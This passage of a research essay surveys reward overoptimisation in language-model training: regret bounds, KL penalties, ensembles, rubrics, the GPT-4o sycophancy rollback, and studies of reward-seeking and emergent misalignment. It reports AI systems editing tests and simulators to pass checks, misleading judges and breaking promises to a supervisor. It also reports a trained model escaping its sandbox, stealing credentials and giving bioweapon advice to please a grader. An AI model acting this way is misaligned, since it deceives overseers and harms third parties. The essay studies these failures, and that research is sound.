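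Now suppose the chance of an error above s points is e^(−s), which is a light tail. Raising the average score by 10 points in the same way would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, so a KL penalty would discourage it. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies always achieve arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement. With light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit.

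They then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on ordinary text from a language model looked light-tailed. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but the language model was very unlikely to produce it. A policy that produced it just 1% of the time would diverge from the language model by 13 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it can't rule out worse strings, but it found no sign of the catastrophic case.

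That does not explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in real reward models depend on quality. In their example, quality follows a bell curve, and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right. It makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one standard deviation of average. These errors are light-tailed and average zero. Yet about one answer in 800 is a mediocre one that scores above 6, while only one in a billion is actually that good. Selecting for high scores would therefore almost always pick mediocre answers, however large the sample. For quality to fall below its starting level, the largest errors would have to be on worse-than-average answers, such as long, rambling ones.

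Capping the score rules out heavy-tailed errors, since no error can exceed the cap. But in some tasks the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a system that trades shares, where a few days can account for much of the profit or loss. If the developers cap its reward, they penalise a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

### Small average error, large loss

Even a reward model with tiny errors on average can lead a policy badly astray. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit for any method that draws answers from a fixed model and chooses with an imperfect reward model. Their measure of failure is regret, the difference in true reward between an ideal policy and the answers actually chosen. In the worst case,

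regret ≥ ¼ × √(coverage × average squared error).

The average is over the fixed model's own answers. The coverage number is large when that model rarely gives the answers the ideal policy would give. If those answers make up one in 10,000 of its output, coverage is 10,000. (Confusingly, a high number means poor coverage.)

Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1 and the reward model's average squared error is 0.0001, which is excellent. The formula still gives a regret of at least 0.25, a quarter of the scale. A reward model would have this error if it scored 9,999 answers exactly right and one completely wrong. If only one answer in 10,000 is good, all the error could be on the good answers. The test data would almost never include one, so the reward model would look nearly perfect.

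This is a worst case, and a given reward model may do much better, but the problem also appears in practice. Huang and colleagues had several language models solve school mathematics problems and used an open reward model to choose among their solutions. As the number of samples grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. The true reward was whether the answer was correct, so vague or conflicting preferences did not cause the fall.

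*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a related guarantee for policies that developers train. It bounds regret in terms of the judge's error on the answers developers labelled and how well those answers cover the range between the trained policy and the ideal one. A million labels on familiar answers may therefore help less than a few thousand on the kinds of answers the policy is moving towards.

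### From a poor answer to a catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks when optimising an imperfect reward would be disastrous, rather than cause a harmless error such as a wrong answer to a riddle. It studies consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome, not how the system achieved it. Developers need such objectives if they want a system to do things that nobody knows how to do. For example, they can reward a cure for cancer without knowing the steps.

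One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A very capable agent loosens the limits and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The reported figures improve while the risk of a huge blackout grows. An incompetent agent would be safe because it couldn't get a code change accepted.

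Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe reward must contain. In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and a capable agent can reach only some outcomes, which the designer can't identify in advance. Let q be the share of outcomes that are safe, v the required chance of a safe result and α the chance that any particular outcome turns out to be reachable. Then

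information needed ≥ (1/α) × D(v, q),

where D(v, q) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that does so with probability q.

The factor 1/α appears because the designer has to prepare for many different situations. If one outcome in 1,000 is reachable, it is as if the agent will face one of 1,000 possible sets of outcomes. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest reward in that set, so the reward has to give a safe outcome the highest value in most of the sets.

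Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, the designer wants at least a 50% chance of safety, and one outcome in a billion is reachable. D is then about 2.3 bits, so the reward must contain at least 2.3 billion bits of information about preferences. A comparison between two given answers supplies at most one bit, so a designer relying only on comparisons would need at least 2.3 billion of them. The largest collection described earlier had 40 million. The paper's estimate for the coding agent is far higher, because describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

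These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent, so learning that one blackout is bad provides no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that the requirement stays about as large. But they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. A group such as "the lights stay on all year" doesn't fit this, because some sequence of events without blackouts is nearly always reachable, even though any exact sequence is almost impossible to bring about. For such a group, α is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits.

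The theorem also limits only the total information, which needn't come from comparisons. Leike and Barnett would point out that a pretrained language model has already learned from a vast amount of text about what people want. So the theorem weakens the idea that a modest set of comparisons is enough on its own much more than the idea that comparisons select knowledge the model already has.

The theorem also concerns an agent that perfectly maximises a reward fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues note that today's systems mostly stop learning before deployment and aren't explicitly maximising anything afterwards. They might still behave as if they were, depending on what training instils.

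The paper's result for weaker optimisation is more hopeful. Under mild conditions, for any amount of information, however small, optimising against some reward with that much information, at some level of pressure, will do better than leaving the policy unchanged. This is the rising part of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. The theorem doesn't show where the curve peaks, which makes the result difficult to use in practice.

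### Whether exact checks escape the limit

If verifiable rewards avoid overoptimisation, developers can optimise much harder for capabilities than for preferences, which need a learned reward model. This is an inference from these studies' results, since none of them compares the two kinds of reward directly.

When a check captures exactly what developers want, optimising against it does seem to avoid these problems. Aouad and colleagues' data limit no longer applies, because it arises from comparisons covering only so many answers, and a checker gives the right verdict on any answer. That leaves only the limit from K, which at 20 nats is about 6.3 standard deviations, compared with 4.17 for a reward model trained on 300,000 comparisons. The average squared error in Huang and colleagues' formula is zero, so the formula no longer makes any regret unavoidable. A score that can only be 0 or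 1 also can't have a heavy tail. More optimisation might stop improving the results, but it wouldn't make them worse.

Most checks cover only part of the goal, though. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a checker for mathematics usually looks at the final answer and ignores the reasoning. A policy can then earn full reward by guessing correctly or inventing a justification. Such gaps act like a reward model's errors, except that more comparisons won't remove them, so someone has to notice the omission and write a better check.

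An exact check also stays exact only if the policy can't interfere with it. The grid agent's simulator tests had definite results, but the agent changed the simulator. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers objectives such as the number of unit tests passed, so an exact check offers no special protection when a capable agent is acting in the world.

The escape therefore works, but only for tasks such as proving a stated theorem, where the check and the goal coincide and the policy can't tamper with the checker. There, developers can apply as much optimisation as their resources allow. With a learned score they have to stop near the peak, and on Aouad and colleagues' formula, moving the peak by one nat takes 2.7 times as many comparisons. This difference favours capabilities even if Millidge is right that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy, because it concerns how much optimisation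 each kind of reward can withstand.

Capability gains could narrow the difference by producing better judges. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand more optimisation, and reward models that reason before judging become more accurate as the underlying model improves. But a stronger policy can also search further for answers that its judge overrates. Which effect is larger depends on how fast the judge's worst errors shrink, which tests of average accuracy don't measure.

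## How far the known remedies help

Even without a more accurate reward model, developers can limit how far a policy moves from its starting point. This helps because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data. A KL penalty limits the movement throughout training, and early stopping ends training before quality falls.

### Staying near the starting point

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. With a single reward model, a KL penalty prevented the fall in gold reward only when its weight, β, was as high as 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

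Early stopping can at best reach the peak of the curve, and developers first have to find that peak. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small policies to summarise forum posts. As a policy moved further from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, but the scores it gave kept rising. The scores therefore didn't show when to stop, so developers need a separate measure of quality, such as new human ratings.

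A KL penalty can also fail to stop a policy from cheating. In one experiment in *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a policy had to write code that solved arithmetic puzzles and return the test file unchanged. The reward came from running the test file the policy returned, so the policy could pass by editing the tests. The policy cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty the team tried, up to β = 0.01.

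A rough calculation shows why the penalty was too weak. About 10% of the example answers that the policy first learned from contained this trick. If the policy started out cheating at that rate and ended up cheating every time, with no other change, it would move log 10, or 2.3 nats, from its starting point. At β = 0.01 that subtracts 0.023 points, while passing the tests adds a full point. A much larger β would outweigh the reward for cheating, but it would also penalise honest progress. A policy that went from solving 20% of the puzzles to solving all of them would move 1.6 nats, about 70% as far.

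Developers can improve on a fixed KL penalty by periodically resetting its reference point to the latest version of the policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared this method with a fixed penalty and one that weakened during training, and found that the resets worked best. The paper attributes this to keeping the policy close to a region where the reward model had already proved reliable. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves between resets, but not how far it moves in total.

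### Assuming the worst

A KL penalty discourages every change, good or bad. Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) suggests a more selective remedy, assuming that an outcome is bad whenever its value is uncertain. But an ordinary reward model's score doesn't show whether the model was trained on thousands of similar answers or none.

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Their disagreement gives a rough measure of uncertainty, because if they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the output layer's initial weights and the order of the examples. They then tried two pessimistic rules for combining the scores. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

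In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, gold reward did not fall under either rule. It ended about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of them were wrong. In reinforcement learning, gold reward still fell somewhat, but a KL penalty with β = 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented this without noticeably reducing quality.

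Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both rules from one formula. They treat an answer's reward as uncertain, with a probability for each possible score r, and imagine an adversary who shifts probability towards the low scores. The adversary pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. The worst it can achieve is

pessimistic score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β)).

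When β is very large, the adversary can hardly change anything, so the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β), which is the rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance.

### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Suppose three reward models learned from the same comparisons, in which the longer answer was usually better. They now score three answers to a new question.

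| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Off-topic | 8.0, 0.3, 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correct at first, then pages of padding | 5.1, 5.0, 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.5 |

The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the short one because one model badly overrates the off-topic answer. Using the lowest score corrects this, but the padded answer ranks first under either rule because all three models have learned to overrate length. With β = 0.1, the formula reduces the off-topic answer's score from 2.9 to about 0.4, but the padded answer's score only from 5.0 to 4.97.

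Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found errors of this kind in reward models trained on human preferences. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

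Ensembles of reward models helped more when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-N sampling on summaries of forum posts, such an ensemble produced a 90% win rate over the starting policy, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

But some errors were common to every reward model in the ensemble. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble scored overall quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it scored only factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble measures uncertainty well in borderline cases but underestimates it far from the training data, where all its models may extrapolate in the same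 wrong direction.

Adding more reward models to an ensemble doesn't remove the errors they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimising against an ensemble approaches the result of optimising the true reward, at a rate of 1/√n for n members. That can happen only if the members' errors cancel out. If half of the variance in each model's error is shared, averaging five models cuts the variance by 40%, and adding more can never cut it by more than half. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of models judged a policy's answers to mathematics problems. Late in training, their combined reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell, just as it had with a single judge.

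Ono and colleagues compared a single reward model with an ensemble of three that subtracted a multiple of the variance. The table gives the win rate against a reference answer, judged by a stronger model. The last column shows their own method, which uses a single reward model.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Pessimistic ensemble | Ono and colleagues' method |
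|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| General requests, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| General requests, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than the single reward model on every summary test. On general requests, it prevented the damage that the single model caused, but the policy ended up only about as good as it was before training. Its members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar, which may have put the ensemble at a disadvantage. However, larger members didn't help the smallest policy.

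Ono and colleagues' method calculates how small a change to the reward model's last layer would reverse whether it rates an answer better or worse than the policy's other answers to the same prompt. Training then gives less weight to ratings that are easily reversed. The method still needed a KL penalty, because gold reward collapsed when the penalty's coefficient, β, was only 0.001. The team also used the stronger judge's verdicts to choose every method's settings, and real developers have no such judge.

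Millidge's advice therefore works for errors like the one on the off-topic answer, where the uncertainty is visible. It doesn't work when reward models are confidently wrong, and pessimism raises the relative reward for those errors by lowering the scores of other answers. Uncertainty about value is easy to handle only if the system can detect it. The system must also learn to do this, including for answers unlike any in its training data. Even without shared errors, five scores give only a crude estimate of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in the variance estimate at about 71%.

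A reward model could instead measure how unfamiliar an answer is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose representations inside the reward model are far from those of the starting policy's answers. This might catch the padded answer even though all three models agree on it, but it would also penalise an excellent answer that was unfamiliar.

### Collecting new labels

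Developers can also ask people to compare the policy's current answers, then train the reward model on those comparisons so that such answers are no longer unfamiliar to it. If the policy has started to pad its answers, the new comparisons will include padded ones, raters will reject them, and the next reward model can learn from that. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, and it also avoids Aouad and colleagues' data limit.

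In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with a language model as the judge. A judge trained on the current policy's answers produced better policies than one trained on answers from elsewhere. It also did better than a larger model that was only prompted to judge. But this judge learned from problems with known solutions, so its labels were quicker to obtain and more reliable than human labels.

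New labels also correct only the flaws that raters notice. Padding will disappear if it annoys them, but a persuasive false claim may remain after every round of labeling. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share blind spots.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

A reward model's scores give the policy a fixed target to exploit. Developers can instead have a judge compare the policy's latest answers with one another and reward each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, so the standard rises as the policy improves. Motwani and colleagues found that comparisons worked better than scores in story writing, even when the criteria stayed fixed. In that case, the policy trained with comparisons beat the original model 69.6% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the policy trained with scores.

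A comparison shows only which answer is better, so if all eight answers to a prompt are padded, the best one still earns the full reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, that the judge can still be fooled. They used a large open model as the gold judge, trained smaller judges on its verdicts, and then trained policies against those judges. The gold judge's scores eventually fell for policies trained against judges that gave a verdict straight away, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but became very high for policies trained against judges that reasoned first.

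The policies had earned many of those high scores by writing text that misled the judge instead of doing what the user asked. The same tactic also misled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark that compares pairs of answers, where a policy with only 8 billion parameters won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Training with judges that compared answers also produced a policy that outranked much stronger models. The gold judge was supposed to represent true quality in this experiment, so its scores alone would have made the training look successful.

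This was hard to predict from the small judges' test results. After training, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge about equally often on ordinary answers, yet they produced very different policies.

### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, such as whether a story has a clear plot, that a model applies to each answer. It lets developers say what they want instead of leaving a reward model to infer it. But when Motwani and colleagues trained a policy on a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum while the policy's win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. When they trained policies on one criterion at a time, performance on that criterion kept improving, but the stories' overall quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined.

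That is why the full method adds a criterion every 100 steps and gives the newest one half of the total weight. The policy kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. However, someone has to write the list of criteria in advance, and the method stops working when the list runs out.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to add penalties during training. This model regularly reads the policy's answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. In counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks, while the penalties allowed longer training and gave better results. The penalties still helped after the team retrained the reward model on the habits it had found, so new training data alone hadn't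 solved the problem.

Rubrics don't make up for a weak judge. Liu and colleagues gave the non-reasoning judges rubrics written by the gold judge, but the resulting policies were still poor. They had also added a rule against manipulative answers to the judging instructions after seeing some in early tests, but the policies still got round it.

### What an exact check leaves open

Verifiable rewards remove the judge's errors, but the check can still miss things that matter. Damani and colleagues trained a model to repair faulty programs, with unit tests as the reward. Its instructions were to correct the code without rewriting it. The model learned to rewrite whole functions anyway, because the tests didn't measure the size of an edit or how easily a programmer could follow it.

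Their story-writing experiment shows that a narrow reward can also neglect variety, although the reward there was a model's judgment rather than an exact check. More than half of the trained model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten. Each story might be acceptable on its own, but a reward that scores stories one at a time can't penalize the model for writing too many similar ones.

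Damani and colleagues add a second network, a discriminator, which learns to tell answers written by people from the policy's. The policy's reward is zero if its answer fails the check. Otherwise it is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the answer. As a pattern becomes common in the policy's answers, the discriminator learns to recognise it and the reward for it drops. In the arithmetic puzzles, cheating fell to 1% and the share of puzzles truly solved rose from 20% to 60%.

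The method depends on good examples and on the discriminator's input. When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied on their length, and training became unstable. Short descriptions of plot, style and tone gave better results.

### What the remedies cost

A strong KL penalty can cancel most of the gains from training. When Motwani and colleagues added one to their full method, the win rate against the original model fell from 73.9% to 50.5%, so the trained model was barely better than the original. In one test in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Training had been increasing the share of correct answers among those that passed the check, and the penalty pulled the policy back towards the starting model's mix of right and wrong answers. Early stopping doesn't have this side effect, but it forgoes any further gains that a better reward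 would have allowed after the peak.

Pessimism does little harm when disagreement within the ensemble predicts error well, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments. When it doesn't, pessimism steers the policy away from good answers as well as bad ones. In Ono and colleagues' summary tests, the ensemble lowered the win rate by 7 to 26 percentage points.

New labels take time to collect, and the number of answers has grown. A full run by Liu and colleagues produced at least 1.2 million answers, compared with about 300,000 for InstructGPT. Raters can label a sample, but rare errors may not appear in it. If raters can't tell which of two answers is better, no number of new labels can improve the policy.

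Comparisons and reasoning judges take computing power that developers could have used to train the policy. Comparing every pair takes 28 judgements per criterion for eight answers and 120 for 16. Motwani and colleagues suggest tournaments, which need fewer judgements. Liu and colleagues used as many processors to run their reasoning judges as to train the policy.

Developers who rely on an exact check are limited to tasks that have one. In Damani and colleagues' tests, a model trained with an added discriminator repaired programs about as accurately as one trained on the unit tests alone, and its stories won slightly fewer comparisons. The loss in performance could be larger where the best solution looks nothing like human work, because a correct answer that no person would have written earns almost no reward.

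## What a trained model learns from its reward

All these remedies are meant to make the reward a better measure of what people want. But even a perfect reward depends only on what a policy does, and policies can do the same thing for different reasons. Training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely without determining the reason for it.

Suppose developers train an AI bookkeeper, and a grader rewards it for pointing out columns of figures that don't add up. The bookkeeper might learn a habit of checking sums. It might learn to care whether the accounts are accurate, which is the developers' reason for rewarding it. Or it might learn to do whatever the grader approves of.

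| Situation | Habit of checking sums | Aim of accurate accounts | Aim of pleasing the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a column doesn't add up | Reports it | Reports it | Reports it |
| An invoice for goods that never arrived, and a grader that would notice | Misses it | Reports it | Reports it |
| A column that doesn't add up, and a grader that only checks whether the totals match | Reports it | Reports it | Changes a figure so that they match |
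| A column that doesn't add up, and no grader | Reports it | Reports it | Hard to predict |

As in the bakery example, the developers can't tell from training scores which one they have. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives two real examples. An agent that earned rewards for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was. A network that seemed to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

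Developers can correct such mistakes with more varied training cases. If they move the coin, an agent that only runs right stops earning rewards. An aim of pleasing the grader is harder to remove, because a policy that works out what each grader rewards will also do so in the new cases. Højmark and colleagues call it reward-seeking when a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which can happen without any thought of a grader, as when a model skips difficult tests out of habit. A reward-seeker can also behave perfectly as long as a good grader is checking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes related aims that also score well in training, such as maximising the reward for a single action.

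### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but invented figures show how a moderate change in them could lead to flattery being rewarded over honesty. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while the user signal gives the flattering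 answer 2 points more. The honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall if the primary signal has 80% of the weight, but the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher if that share falls to 60%.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem, since it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new signal rewarded. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

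Because this reward was faulty, the episode doesn't show what an accurate one would have taught the model. It also doesn't show why the model flattered people, since a habit of agreeing would have produced much the same answers as an aim of winning approval.

### Traits that accompany success

A model can learn a related fault even when the reward is exact. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic questions, each with four answer options and another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The team varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test.

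Soubki and colleagues describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait's average level changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that anyone can read off an answer, such as agreement with a suggestion, it becomes

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if answers that show the trait tend to gain probability.

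Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are correct. The model follows the suggestion in three quarters of its correct answers and a third of its wrong ones, so half of all its answers follow the suggestion. One update then makes every correct answer 20% more likely. Correct answers rise to 48% of the total and wrong ones fall to 52%, so the share that follow the suggestion rises to 53.3%. The model agrees more often because agreement was more common among correct answers, even though agreement itself was not rewarded.

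The equation must hold for any update, so the fact that it tracks the trait is not evidence for a theory of what models learn. Calculating ω also requires the updated model, so the equation can measure how a trait spreads to new questions but can't predict it. The model was also tiny and could barely do the sums, which made a suggestion that is right half the time useful. A stronger model would gain less from relying on it.

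### Separating the grader's wishes from the developer's

Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking directly by training models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented claims about what the grader wants as fact. Putting such a claim in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may not believe it or may recognise it as a test.

One copy of a model was trained on documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer loops. A second copy was trained on documents with these preferences swapped. The grader gap is the rate at which the first copy writes comprehensions minus the rate at which the second does. It is positive if the model follows the grader's preference and negative if it follows the users'. The documents must include the users' opposing preference because a model that tries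 to help users might otherwise treat the grader's preference as evidence of theirs.

The team applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities without safety training. Using three features of coding style and 14 coding tests, they set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against all three. Results changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the models hadn't simply become better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

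The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
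| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. It did so about as often after learning that the leadership demanded honesty, but almost never after learning that the grader rewarded it. In one transcript, the model wrote that the leadership counted any broken promise as a failure but that the grader would only run unit tests, and then broke the promise. The late checkpoint's gap was also much larger than the earlier checkpoint's in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a regulatory report.

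The researchers checked the measurement on three models that they had trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the models that favoured the grader and the leadership, but the model that was supposed to favour users sided slightly with the grader in three of four tests. They attribute this to that model's training, since it had learned its role less firmly than the others. If the method does lean towards the grader, the size of any one gap is less reliable than the increase between checkpoints. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model would behave. The method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

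### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning itself causes the trend, because a model can do well under almost any reward by working out what the grader will score highly. *Physics of RL* explores this in a toy mathematical model and proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model is at first 1,000 times as likely to use a habit that suits one environment as to reason about its grader. Both earn full reward, and each round of training doubles the weight of whatever earned it. After 20 rounds in a single environment, both have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 1,000 times as likely. If the same 20 rounds are spread over 20 environments that each need a different habit, each habit doubles only once. Reasoning about the grader works in all of them,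 so it doubles 20 times and ends up about 500 times as likely as any one habit.

In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still prevail if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety required by about the same factor.

Aiming to do what the developers intended would also work in every environment with a good grader. Variety therefore explains why general aims might replace narrow habits, but not which general aim the model ends up with. That depends partly on the grader's mistakes, because a reward-seeker gains an advantage each time the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend. Bushnaq made this argument about raters who prefer flattery. It also depends on the model's dispositions before reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics,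 in which these initial dispositions influence which ones grow. Establishing good aims early might therefore help.

### How far misbehaviour spreads

Training that teaches a model to cheat on coding tests can also make it misbehave in other ways, so models don't learn only narrow habits. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) reported it in a model that was given information about reward hacks and then trained in exploitable environments from Anthropic's own production training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper about the opposite effect, notes that the model began to misbehave in other ways, including by trying to sabotage safety work, at about the same point in training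 as it learned to cheat.

The apparent reason for an act seems to affect what a model learns from it. Inoculation prompting instructs a model to misbehave during training, so that it misbehaves less once the instruction is removed. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a version of this reduced the spread of misbehavior from reward hacking to other situations. Presumably, cheating on request teaches a model less about what kind of system it is. But the model may need to be given the reason at the time it acts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, then let them learn to cheat on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. The documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

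The effect is also hard to measure outside a large company. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied it at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and found low rates of misalignment with fairly wide margins of error. They agreed with a reader that these results made it hard to say much about inoculation prompting.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study at Anthropic, found a different pattern. The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised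 attacks. The trained model still appeared aligned where there was no clear grader and no misbehaviour that would earn a high reward. The researchers found no self-preservation, sabotage of research or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which a model that learned to write insecure code began to admire Hitler and recommend theft. One explanation it offers is that the Claude model had an innocent reason for cheating, which was to pass its training, and so didn't start acting like a villain in general. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests that quick reflexes, such as a clickbait writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, while elaborate plans appear only when they serve a goal, and hacking a website rarely helps with an ordinary request.

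If misbehaviour stays within graded tasks, that is less worrying than if the model had become malicious in general. But other requests can be made to look like graded tasks. Anthropic could get the model to help with requests it normally refused by adding a visible grader and a note that it would be graded. Much of the work that companies give to AI agents also resembles a graded task, with tests to pass and targets to meet. Ordinary alignment tests may also miss the problem, since Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from them that the model was misaligned.

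Better training may reduce the danger. In a September 2026 assessment of real security incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had become less common over successive production models. It suspects improved training environments are the reason, but admits that its pre-release checks had not revealed such severe misalignment.

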